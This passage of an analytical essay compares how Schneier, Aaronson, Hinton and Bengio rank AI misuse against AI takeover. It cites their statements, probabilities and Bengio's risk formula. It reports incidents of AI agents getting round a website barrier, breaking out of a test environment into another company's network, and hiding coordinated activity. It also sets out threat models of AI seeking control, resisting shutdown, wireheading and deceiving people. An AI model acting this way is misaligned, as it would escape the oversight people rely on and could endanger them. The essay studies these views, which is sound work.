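Schneier took the idea furthest in a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, which he later published as *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026). He uses "hacking" broadly, to include any clever use of a system's rules that its designers didn't want, such as exploiting a tax loophole. Someone might tell an AI system to search the world's tax codes for loopholes, or the system might exploit one unprompted while working on something else. He calls both dangerous, "but the second is worse because we might never know it happened."

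Schneier illustrates this with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests and went undetected for years. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for engine software that gives the best performance and passes the tests. Unless the engineer rules it out, the system might come up with the same cheat, and nobody would realize it. In 2023 Schneier was still quoting his own prediction that people would see new security risks coming, but he could now imagine a harm that they might not notice even after it had occurred.

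Yet in September 2026, Schneier wrote in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* that he was "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about AI acting autonomously. He was responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked government websites. In one case, agents looking for a health statistic in Australia were blocked, probed the site for weaknesses, and got the file from another of the agency's servers. Schneier pointed out that the file was public and objected to calling this a cyberattack.

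He has a point about the headlines, but the harmless result is only partly reassuring. The agents looked for a way around a deliberate barrier, and they might have done the same if the file had been secret. Schneier did acknowledge in the post that AI systems occasionally attack other networks on their own.

Schneier ranked the two dangers differently in the talk and the September post, though the rankings may be consistent. In the talk, he compared two ways of exploiting a loophole and thought the undetected one was worse. In the post, he discussed which kind of computer attack worried him more at the moment. So misuse is his main fear if "main" means the danger that worries him most today, but not clearly if it means the worst danger.

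Like Reiner, Schneier worries about the power of AI companies, a concern that fits neither label. His 2026 *Essays* include a July article he wrote with Nathan Sanders, whose subheading calls the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "society's greatest risk." Newspapers often write subheadings themselves, however. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (November 30, 2026), Schneier says that whether AI strengthens or weakens people's control over their lives depends mostly on the economic system around it.

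He also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what to do. They want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), Schneier calls export controls, kill switches and pauses "all futile." He argues that most of them apply in only one country and that they don't affect models people run on their own computers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had just released a model that rivaled the American ones and that anyone could download. He thinks any regulation would have to be global, which seems almost impossible to him, so he wants defenders to have the best AI available.

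Schneier has become more concerned about AI that acts without instructions, which he described in 2022 as mostly science fiction and now sees more and more often. But the harms he describes are hidden loopholes, deleted databases and break-ins, which give no reason to think he has come to believe AI could cause human extinction.

### Aaronson's Orthodox and Reform camps

Aaronson set out his position in *Reform AI Alignment* in November 2022, about halfway through a year at OpenAI. He responds to the complaint that worrying about AI is a kind of religion by joking that, if it is one, it is now big enough to have a Reform branch as well as an Orthodox one. He identifies the Orthodox branch with Yudkowsky and MIRI, counts himself among the Reform, and lists eight differences between the two branches.

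| Question | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What decides humanity's fate? | A few elite engineers, in the next decade or two | AI together with war, climate and politics |
| Is it worth persuading the public? | Not very, since most people can't understand the issue | Yes, it is close to a moral duty |
| What is the danger? | A misaligned AI that deceives people and destroys them | That too, but at least as much AI that bad people turn into a weapon |
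| Is research on today's systems useful? | Only slightly | Yes, it is one of the few ways to test ideas |
| How fast would disaster come? | Perhaps within hours or days | Slowly, with decades of warning that people fail to act on |
| Should someone use AI to stop others from building a dangerous one? | Perhaps, even by worldwide surveillance | The attempt might cause the disaster |
| What about mainstream science? | It is too slow | It has to be won over |
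| How far does pure intelligence get an AI? | Far enough to take over the world | Not far without electricity, access to the physical world and probably human allies |

The third and most relevant difference is that Aaronson takes misaligned AI seriously but worries "at least as much" about people who would weaponize AI. He expects them to pose an existential risk "much earlier in any case." He thinks misuse could itself destroy civilization, whereas most people who emphasize misuse have scams or terrorist attacks in mind.

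Two of his other points help explain why he expects misuse to become an existential risk first. If AI improves gradually, and if it needs human allies before it can do much damage alone, there will be a long period in which people could use it to cause a catastrophe but it could not cause one by itself. The disagreement is mainly about how long that period will last.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the AI 2027 forecast, replied in the comments that it might last about a year. He put the chance that people would destroy the world with AI during that year at around 5 percent, and the risk from misaligned AI afterward much higher. If he is right, misuse comes first, but misalignment is still the bigger danger. Aaronson doesn't say in his post how many years he means by "much earlier."

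Kokotajlo also thought the last four rows misrepresented the Orthodox side. He pointed out that even Yudkowsky had often suggested an AI's rise might take as long as six months. He added that no one denied an AI would need electricity and help. The question was how hard these would be to get for a system that could pretend to be friendly, persuade people and hack computers.

Aaronson's work at OpenAI fit his concern about misuse. It included developing a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that shows a text came from an AI model. The watermark could expose AI-written propaganda or student essays, but would do little to stop an AI system that was plotting against people.

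He described his fears more concretely in an early 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said AI was part of a "stew of worries" that also included climate change, authoritarian governments, nuclear weapons and pandemics worse than Covid-19, and that these could make one another worse. For example, the United States had restricted chip sales to China partly because of worries about AI, which might make China more aggressive toward Taiwan. He thought it very likely that hostile states would use AI and that people would use it to help plan terrorist attacks. But he expected the first such harms to fall far short of destroying civilization and to give governments a reason to impose restrictions.

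### Why Aaronson was not terrified

In March 2023, Aaronson wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?* to answer friends who kept asking why he wasn't more frightened. He starts with an emotional reason. He was a gifted child whom other children bullied and school administrators held back. The demand that he fear a being simply because it is alien and much smarter than he is reminds him of those bullies. He presents this as an explanation of his feelings, and concedes that Yudkowsky could list at least thirty differences between the two cases.

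Aaronson's main argument concerns the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a machine far smarter than Einstein might care about nothing except making paperclips. Aaronson accepts that such a machine could exist, but doubts that it would arise easily. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. A paperclip maximizer would have to master moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own goal.

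Aaronson supports this with the example of the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted more of the best scientists and won. That is weak evidence about machines, because learning may improve people's goals by building on a capacity for sympathy that an AI system may lack. Aaronson anticipates objections of this kind. His stronger point is that nobody can say exactly what ChatGPT's goal is. If future systems also have several loose goals, the picture of a machine with a single overriding goal may be misleading.

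In the essay, Aaronson put the probability that the generative AI race would play "a central causal role" in human extinction at around 2 percent. This figure covers every way the race might lead to extinction, including misuse, so his probability for AI takeover alone can't have been higher than about 2 percent. He thought an existential catastrophe of some sort in the coming century was far more likely, because of nuclear war, climate change or the collapse of ecosystems. He expected AI to be involved somehow, because it would be involved in everything.

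Aaronson gave a similar or even higher probability that the AI race would help save humanity, and he favored continuing AI research "with extreme caution." He was working for OpenAI at the time, which gave him a reason to see the company's work in a good light. About twelve weeks later, the extinction statement came out with his name on it. Signing it was consistent with his views, since a 2 percent chance that everyone dies is easily large enough to make preventing it a global priority.

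### What changed by 2025

In 2025, Aaronson read a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and wrote a post with the same title before the book was published. He recalls that in about 2008 he considered Yudkowsky's warnings "comically premature." Since then, he writes, AI systems have lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their own evaluations, as Yudkowsky predicted, and companies have raced one another and dropped their safety commitments. Aaronson concludes that governments should be more cautious about AI and that citizens should pressure them if they refuse.

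Aaronson was still "not nearly as confident" of doom as Yudkowsky and Soares. He suspected that practical obstacles would slow an AI that tried to cover the planet with self-replicating machines, a point he had also made against the Orthodox in 2022. In 2023 he had rejected the version of the orthogonality thesis that matters in practice, but now he said he didn't know whether it was true. In the comments he added that he couldn't rule out AI agents taking charge of critical infrastructure and weapons within two years. He did not give a new probability to replace the 2 percent.

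The book's website quotes Aaronson as wanting everyone who cares about the future to read it and keep its thesis in mind. The quotation leaves out the opening words of that sentence in his post, "regardless of how much they agree or disagree," so it sounds more like agreement, as Schneier's shortened endorsement does.

Before the events of 2026, Aaronson had told Filan that he would be more scared once an AI system deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself across the internet and covered its tracks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's network. This comes close to what he described, but he may not count it as the event he had in mind, because the models were looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them, in order to do well on it.

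### Whether Aaronson is an outsider

Aaronson has known the rationalists since around 2006. They are an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and overlaps with effective altruism. He and Yudkowsky read each other's blogs. He calls some rationalists his friends, and in 2025 he debated Soares at one of their conferences. But he told Filan that he had kept his distance from the AI safety movement for years, partly because it was so secretive and partly because its work seemed to him to have neither mathematics nor data behind it.

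Aaronson's job at OpenAI is a possible source of bias, but it doesn't tie him to effective altruism. The company approached him because people there read his blog, and he was initially skeptical of the offer.

How Aaronson's concern began is harder to judge. He met the argument through the rationalists but was not persuaded for well over a decade, until he saw what systems such as GPT-3 could do. In 2025 he credited both "empirical reality" and the writing of Yudkowsky and Soares with changing his mind. His case should be marked as doubtful, because he got the idea from inside the movement but much of what convinced him came from outside it. Schneier is much easier to classify. His concern grew out of decades in computer security, and his warnings about class breaks predate the book endorsement by at least seven years.

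### Two views of extinction

Schneier and Aaronson both treat AI as one dangerous technology among several, and in 2023 both expected its dangers to develop gradually enough for people to notice. They disagree about how bad the combined result could get. Schneier thinks AI could cause a disaster like a pandemic or a nuclear war, but not extinction. Aaronson thinks it could contribute to extinction, partly by making a nuclear war or another disaster more likely.

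Misuse is Aaronson's main fear if "main" means soonest. He ranks neither misuse nor misalignment as the worse danger, because he believes that either weaponized AI or misaligned AI could be existential. Schneier's signature on the extinction statement is therefore no evidence of concern about AI takeover, and Aaronson's is only partial evidence, though his 2025 views support that reading better than the views he held when he signed.

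| Entry | Schneier | Aaronson |
|---|---|---|
| Statements signed | The extinction statement, which he regretted signing | The extinction statement |
| Soonest danger named | Criminals and other hackers who use AI | People who weaponize AI |
| Likeliest danger named | No explicit ranking | No ranking; about 2 percent for extinction with the AI race as a central cause (2023) |
| Worst outcome named | A catastrophe comparable to a pandemic or nuclear war | Human extinction, with AI as one cause among several |
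| AI takeover | Doubted in 2023; he rejected extinction outright | Doubted in 2023; treated as a real possibility in 2025 |
| Change over time | More concerned by 2026 about AI that causes harm without instructions | Less sure of his objections by 2025, and in favor of more government caution |

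## Geoffrey Hinton: bad actors and AI that takes control

Geoffrey Hinton spent about 50 years developing neural networks, the basis of deep learning, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for that work. He left Google in May 2023 and has warned about AI in many interviews since. He has consistently feared both AI takeover and the misuse of AI by dictators and criminals, though selective quotation can make either look like his main concern. Since the spring of 2023, he has treated takeover as the worst danger, unlike Schneier and Aaronson.

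### The week he left Google

The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's resignation on May 1, 2023, in an article based on an interview with him. His most quoted line was about how hard it would be to stop "bad actors from using it for bad things." Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work "because of the potential for A.I. to be misused." A reader who saw only this coverage would think he was mainly worried about misuse. TechRadar was still using the "bad actors" line in a headline in August 2026, for *Quote of the day by computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI*.

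Other outlets gave a different impression of the same interview. PC Gamer's *'Godfather of Deep Learning' quits Google and warns of AI dangers* has a headline in which Hinton says companies shouldn't expand these systems further until they know whether they can control them. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* keeps the dangers in the order he expected them. Fake images would come first, and later AI might eliminate jobs and even humanity, if it learned to write code without human involvement.

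His other interviews that week make his ranking clearer. CNN asked him about researchers such as Timnit Gebru, who had clashed with Google over the harms of language models. He replied that their concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as AI becoming smarter than people and taking over. On May 3 he spoke at a conference hosted by MIT Technology Review. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that his "big worry" was that someone would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and that the systems would get carried away with gaining control.

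Two days later he appeared on PBS NewsHour. In the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, he lists fake news, political polarization and unemployment, then says he wants to talk about "a different risk," superintelligent AI taking control from people. He said he had left Google so that he could discuss that risk without thinking about the effect on the company. Three days earlier, Fortune had linked his regret to misuse.

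Hinton's choice to talk about AI takeover doesn't prove that he ranked it first among the dangers, since he had other reasons to discuss it. He told PBS that many people were already talking about the other risks. He also thought that governments could cooperate against takeover, as they had against nuclear war, because it would threaten the Chinese, Americans and Europeans alike. But takeover was the only danger he called existential in the PBS interview, and he had earlier compared it directly with other concerns on CNN.

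Hinton feared bad actors before he feared AI itself. The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* reports that he had long hated autonomous weapons and worried that people like Vladimir Putin would use AI to spread fake news. He said he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity, and added, "Now I think there's a significant chance of that."

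He had been less definite in March 2023, when a CBS interviewer asked him for the probability. He joked that it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent," then settled on "not inconceivable." The forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* reproduces the exchange and concludes that he seemed more concerned about misuse, but concedes that the interview was not very strong evidence. That reading was fair at the time but out of date within two months.

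### What he feared when he signed

*"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (Allyn, 2023), an NPR report broadcast on May 27, three days before the extinction statement came out, includes another interview with Hinton. He described misalignment directly, warning that AI systems smarter than people "might get bad motives and take control."

Allyn then told listeners that Hinton meant something more like sophisticated disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections, not a robot invasion of the White House. Hinton did think a superintelligent system would work by manipulating people, so Allyn's explanation may reflect something Hinton said off the air. But Allyn didn't say who would run the campaigns, and many listeners would have pictured a foreign government. They would have taken Hinton's warning about misaligned AI as a warning about misuse.

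The NPR report also explains why Hinton hadn't signed the pause letter two months earlier. He thought a pause made no sense as a remedy, because the research would happen in China instead.

### Why an AI system might want control

Hinton's argument that AI could take control starts with subgoals, the intermediate steps toward a goal. On PBS he gave the example of a trip to the airport, where finding a taxi is a subgoal. An AI system that can set its own subgoals will learn that one of them, getting more control, makes almost every other goal easier to achieve. People may therefore give it a reasonable goal and still end up with a system that seeks power.

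The system wouldn't need a body, because it could persuade people to act for it. Hinton compared humanity to a two-year-old whose parent offers it peas or cauliflower. The child doesn't realize it could refuse both. An AI system that had read Machiavelli and every novel ever written would be at least as good as the parent at limiting people's choices without their noticing. Hinton declined to discuss whether such a system would be sentient, since the argument doesn't depend on it.

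*Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) quotes Hinton as saying that the research question is how to prevent AI systems "from ever wanting to take control," and that nobody knows the answer. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he says people would have no chance of keeping control if the machines wanted it. So he places his hope in shaping what the systems want rather than in restraining them afterward.

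Bad actors make this harder, because even if researchers worked out how to build a safe system, a government could choose not to build one. When PBS asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, Hinton answered, "It's the combination." He said defense departments were developing much of the technology, and some of them would rather build in an instruction to kill certain people than an instruction to be nice to everyone. At the MIT conference, he said researchers would have to make AI beneficial in a world where some people want robot soldiers.

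The weakest part of the argument in 2023 was the assumption that AI systems have goals in the required sense. Aaronson had objected that nobody could say exactly what ChatGPT's goal was. Hinton worried partly about a future in which someone gave AI systems the ability to create subgoals, though he thought some versions of ChatGPT could already create them. By 2026, companies were selling agents that divided a task into steps and carried them out, so AI systems that create subgoals were no longer speculative. It remained uncertain whether a system that seeks access or resources for one task would go on to seek control in general.

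### The Nobel speech and the interviews of 2025

After Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, Fortune (2024) emphasized his fear that people might lose control of AI. The article describes a scenario in which AI systems write code to change how they learn and hide from humans.

Hinton balanced the dangers differently in his speech at the Nobel banquet that December. He began with short-term risks, mostly misuse. Authoritarian governments were already using AI for mass surveillance, and criminals were using it for phishing. He said people might soon use it to create terrible new viruses and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He then turned to the longer-term existential threat from digital beings more intelligent than people. He said we have no idea whether we can stay in control of them, and called for urgent research on how to keep them from wanting to take over.

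The speech is good evidence of his views because he chose the words himself, without an interviewer steering him. He discusses misuse first and at greater length but uses the word "existential" only for the threat from AI itself, so a journalist could accurately quote him on either concern.

He made the same distinction in June 2025 on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed under a title that included the words "already lost control." Hinton said that most of the risks, and all of the short-term ones, come from people misusing AI, and that the rest come from AI that becomes very smart and decides it doesn't need us. He said he talked mainly about the second kind because many people doubted that it was real.

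"Most of the risks" refers to the number of different ways things could go wrong. Hinton didn't add up probabilities or deaths, and the phrase doesn't mean that misuse accounts for most of the expected harm. His remark also explains why he talks so much about takeover in interviews. He was trying to correct what he saw as a gap in public understanding, so the time he spends on takeover overstates its share of his worry.

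Hinton did estimate the risk that AI might take control from humans, putting it at 10 to 20 percent in a CBS interview that spring, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports that he compared AI to a tiger cub in the same interview. The cub is harmless for now, but its owner should worry unless they can be sure it won't turn dangerous when it grows up.

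By August 2025 Hinton had proposed preventing that by giving AI something like a maternal instinct (Rogelberg, 2025). A baby gets its way with a far more capable mother because she cares about it, and he thought this was a better model than people trying to dominate machines smarter than themselves. He was still promoting the idea that December, in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. The proposal is a remedy for misalignment, but it would do nothing about a government that deliberately left the instinct out, which was the problem he had raised on PBS.

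The setting could also change what Hinton talked about. In November 2025 he appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University. According to NextShark's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of AI’s dangers*, he spent a significant part of the hour on lost jobs. He and Sanders also warned about autonomous weapons.

### The Senate briefing and the carbon dioxide example

The following year, Sanders brought Hinton to Washington for a private briefing, held on September 16, 2026, for senators of both parties on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (quoted in Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the planned speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software company Hugging Face. Hinton told reporters after the briefing that Congress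 might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

He gave the Atlantic a fuller account of his fears eight days later. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, summarizes the interview, including a thought experiment in which people tell an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would reason that people produce carbon dioxide, so the best way to reduce it is to get rid of them. A really smart system would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and that killing them was probably not what they meant.

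Hinton accepts that greater intelligence would stop a system from misunderstanding its orders by taking them too literally, as the first system in the example does. He worries that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. At present, he said, the main concern of AI systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them," rather than human well-being. People who retell the example often stop at the first system and leave this worry out.

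The smarter system could therefore still be dangerous. It has to keep running to finish its work, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to take control, because people slow it down. Hinton said that a system much smarter than we are would often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done." He thought that even a very benevolent superintelligent system would push people aside when its task required it.

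In the same interview, Hinton said that a bad actor like Putin could give an AI system an evil goal. That would be misuse. "But even if it's not a bad actor," he added, the system might arrive at subgoals "that cause it to want to get rid of people." This addresses the most quoted line of May 2023 almost directly. Keeping AI away from bad actors would prevent the first kind of harm but not the second, because the person who asks for less carbon dioxide has done nothing wrong.

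Hinton cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence. In it, agents told to exploit a software flaw worked together and hid what they were doing. Cooperation and concealment are two of the abilities his scenario requires. But the agents were pursuing a task people had given them, so the incident supports his claim about subgoals much better than it supports the claim that AI would want to get rid of us.

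The regulation Hinton favored would apply to both dangers. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast from October 6, he wanted companies to prove that a powerful model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must for a new medicine. An independent evaluator could check whether a model helps people make viruses and whether it resists shutdown. He was slightly more optimistic after the Senate briefing, but pointed out that the senators who came were already the more worried ones.

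### Huang's objection and the autumn interviews

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the figure of 10 to 20 percent was "not grounded on science." Hinton answered in the Guardian on October 13, the day he signed the containment letter. He said that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

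Huang has a point about the number, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate it. Hinton made much the same point in 2023 with his joke about "naught percent and 100 percent." The bus comparison shows, as Koppel's 1 percent threshold did, that a case for caution doesn't need a precise figure, although the comparison doesn't supply the missing evidence.

Sources also disagree about what the figure measures. Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, while Fox 32 Chicago describes it as the chance that AI takes control. The two probabilities are the same only if takeover always ends in extinction, but an AI system could take control and keep people alive, as Hinton assumes in his comparison with a mother and baby.

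In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) asked Hinton on Channel 4 in November whether AI might exterminate humankind. "I think there is a significant chance of that," Hinton replied. He said a superintelligent system could easily get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle to its goals. He thought researchers were putting far too little effort into working out how people could coexist with such a system.

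### Whether his emphasis moved

Hinton went from worrying about what people would do with AI to worrying more about AI itself, and most of that shift came before the extinction statement. By his own account, he shifted because a chatbot at Google seemed to understand a joke he told it, and because he came to believe that AI smarter than people might be only five years away, rather than 30 to 50. His view of which danger is worst has not changed since. He used nearly the same words, "a significant chance," in the Spectator interview in 2023 and on Channel 4 in 2026.

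Many of the later differences in what Hinton emphasizes come from the occasion. He talked about extermination when asked about it, and about jobs at a forum with Sanders. When he wrote his own text for the Nobel banquet, he included both misuse and AI taking control, and put misuse first because it was the more immediate danger.

Misuse is already happening, but Hinton no longer describes AI takeover as a distant problem. In 2023 he distinguished fake images in the immediate future from a threat to humanity further off. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating.

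He has also become more doubtful about developing AI at all. In May 2023 he told PBS that it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff." In November 2026, TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* quoted him saying that it might have been better never to develop it. On Channel 4 he was unconvinced by Anthropic's argument that it should keep developing AI in case China got there first, although he had cited the prospect of Chinese research when he rejected the pause letter. Still, he told the Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

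Hinton is an outsider by the most important test, which is how his concern began. He traces it to a chatbot he tested at work and to a comparison between computers and brains, the subject he had studied all his life. Identical copies of a digital system can share whatever any one of them learns, which people cannot do. The argument about control as a subgoal is less clearly his own, because writers on AI safety had made it for years, and he doesn't say on PBS where he first heard it.

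| Entry | Hinton |
|---|---|
| Statements signed | The extinction statement, the superintelligence statement and the containment letter; not the pause letter |
| Soonest danger named | Misuse, including fake news, phishing and surveillance, with new viruses and autonomous weapons to follow |
| Likeliest danger named | No ranking; 10 to 20 percent for AI taking control (2025) |
| Worst outcome named | Human extinction, after AI systems take control |
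| AI takeover | Affirmed |
| Change over time | Mainly worried about bad actors before 2023; has called takeover the graver danger since May 2023, and by 2026 expected superintelligent AI sooner and was more willing to slow development |

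## Yoshua Bengio: testimony, essays and a change of research

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Like Hinton, he began warning of catastrophe in 2023, and he has signed four statements, from the pause letter to the containment letter. Bengio has explained his fears at length in his own writing, whereas most of the evidence about Hinton comes from interviews, in which journalists chose the questions and quotations. Bengio has also changed his research because of his fears.

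### Three dangers for the Senate

In July 2023 Bengio submitted *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee. He described the three scenarios that worried him most, starting with people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. He wrote that this was already possible, because a system that can design medicines can also design a chemical or biological weapon for anyone who asks. In the most extreme version, an AI system orders DNA over the internet and hires people to assemble a lethal pathogen without telling them what it is.

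In his second scenario, people use an AI system as a tool and it causes harm that nobody intended. A loan algorithm might discriminate against people of color because its training data was biased, or military officers might trust a computer's faulty recommendation in a nuclear crisis.

Loss of control came third, and Bengio thought it could emerge "in as little as a few years." Like Hinton, he argued that almost any goal could give an AI system a reason to resist being turned off. He compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so the other party can follow the contract's wording while defeating its purpose, even if it understands that purpose.

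Bengio grouped his proposals under four conditions for major harm: who has access to powerful AI, whether it is misaligned, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. He didn't pair each danger with its own remedy, so the table matches his proposals to the dangers they would do most to prevent.

| Danger, in Bengio's order | Space in the list | Proposals that address it most directly |
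|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | About 245 words | Licenses for access, screening of dangerous requests, controls on biological data and organisms |
| Unintended harm by a tool | About 125 words | Independent audits, documented safety analysis |
| Loss of control | About 270 words | Bans on systems likely to develop their own goals until there is clear evidence of safety, limits on what AI can do online |

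Bengio gave misuse and loss of control nearly equal space, and several of his proposals applied to both. For example, he wanted secure laboratories to develop defenses against rogue AI systems and "AI-equipped bad actors." Elsewhere in the testimony he leaned slightly toward loss of control. He warned in his summary that no advanced AI system was demonstrably safe against it, and he spent another paragraph on what a superhuman system could do with internet access and a bank account. He put misuse first in the list, but it was the danger that already existed, so the order is weak evidence of which he thought was worse.

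Bengio also used "misalignment" more broadly than many people who fear AI takeover do. He applied it to a chatbot that insults a user and to a vision system that is worse at recognizing Black people's faces. Counting his uses of the word would therefore exaggerate how much of the testimony is about takeover.

### Five routes to a rogue AI

Two months earlier, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio had explained in more detail how people might lose control of AI. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity.

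Bengio started from two hypotheses. The first is that a machine can have human-level intelligence, because the brain is itself a biological machine. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, partly because its copies could share what they learned, as Hinton also argues. If both are true, someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals. That system could go rogue unless its goals reliably included human well-being, which researchers didn't know how to guarantee.

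Bengio conceded that the argument shows only that someone could build such a system, and he devoted the rest of the essay to five ways it might happen.

1. **Genocidal humans.** Someone with the necessary skills builds a rogue AI and tells it to destroy humanity or part of it. Bengio called this the fastest route. People consumed by hatred or in the grip of psychosis are rare and usually lack the means to kill millions, but a publicly available recipe for rogue AI could give them the means.
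2. **Instrumental goals.** A company or an army gives an AI system an ordinary goal, and the system adopts a harmful subgoal in order to achieve it. Asked to fix climate change, it might design a virus that kills much of the population. This is nearly the same as the carbon dioxide example that Hinton gave the Atlantic in 2026.
3. **Wireheading.** The name comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain, and keeps pressing until it starves. An AI system that found a way to control its own reward might likewise put protecting that reward ahead of everything people had asked of it.
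4. **Human-like AI.** Researchers who want to create something in our image might give it a survival instinct.
5. **Evolutionary pressure.** Companies and armies compete, copy the systems that perform best, and so gradually select for AI that is more autonomous and better at deception.

Only the first route requires anyone to want a catastrophe. It avoids Aaronson's objection about ChatGPT's unclear goals, because a person supplies the goal. But it depends on dangerous systems becoming widely available, and on other people's AI systems failing to stop them. Bengio pointed out that users had needed only a few months to get around ChatGPT's restrictions, and that anyone could write their own instructions for an open-source model.

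His remedies show that he took the human source of the danger as seriously as the technical one. He suggested a ban on giving autonomy to AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, under an international treaty if possible. To reduce the number of genocidal people, he proposed better mental health care, education and nutrition worldwide, less inequality, and an end to war. It's hard to imagine governments achieving all this within the five to 20 years he thought might remain before superhuman AI.

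### The person who releases a dangerous AI on purpose

Bengio's first route has features of both misuse and misalignment. It is misuse by definition, because someone intends the harm and AI helps them do it. But an autonomous system does the killing, and nobody except perhaps its maker can stop it, which is what people who warn about loss of control fear.

The remedies for misuse and misalignment are also hard to separate. Solving the alignment problem would not be enough, because the builder could leave the solution out, as Hinton said some defense departments would. Even if DNA orders were screened, a superintelligent system could look for another weapon.

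If a cult tells an AI system to kill everyone and it obeys, the system has the goal its users intended, so there is a loss of control without misalignment. Bengio also described a military AI, instructed to destroy an enemy's computer networks, that comes to treat people on the enemy's side as obstacles. That case starts as intended harm and becomes misalignment when the system goes further than the army wanted.

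A third kind of person may not think of the result as harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions people who would like superintelligent AI to replace humanity and might deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself. Others might innocently give one that goal because they want a companion that seems more human.

A fear like this is hard to place when sorting signatories into those who fear misuse and those who fear misalignment. Bengio called the genocidal builder the simplest and fastest scenario, so classifying it as misuse would make him look mainly worried about misuse in an essay about rogue AI. Classifying it as misalignment would hide that a person wanted the catastrophe. Splitting it evenly would suggest that he had two separate fears, when he was describing a single event.

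Treating deliberate release as a separate category is more accurate. Bengio made a similar distinction in the essay version of his Senate testimony, whose abstract lists misuse by bad actors and then both intentional and unintentional loss of control.

### A formula with both fears in it

In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio invited experts to estimate the danger by breaking it into four statements. Each assumes society makes no major changes to prevent the danger.

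- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If so, someone will intentionally tell one to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** Even if B or C happens, existing defenses will protect us.

He combined the probabilities like this:

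Risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has a probability of 50 percent, B 40 percent, C 30 percent and D 80 percent. The middle part is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58 percent, and the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.2, or 5.8 percent. The risk would still be 3 percent if nobody gave a malicious instruction, and 4 percent if nobody created a misaligned system.

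The formula is only approximate, as Bengio said. It treats B and C as independent, though lax rules would make both more likely. It also splits people who release a dangerous AI on purpose between B and C. The genocidal builder belongs under B, but someone who gives an AI system a survival instinct because they want it to be humanity's successor fits better under C.

The formula shows why Bengio didn't have to choose between the two fears. B and C both begin with "someone on Earth," so reducing the number of people with access makes both less likely. He estimated that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall risk by almost as much.

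Bengio most feared that somebody would find a better algorithm and suddenly have a system far more intelligent than any other, a scenario that was neither B nor C as such. The people handling the system would be holding "something like dynamite," and he wanted them to be ethical and follow rigorous procedures, which would protect against both malicious and careless orders.

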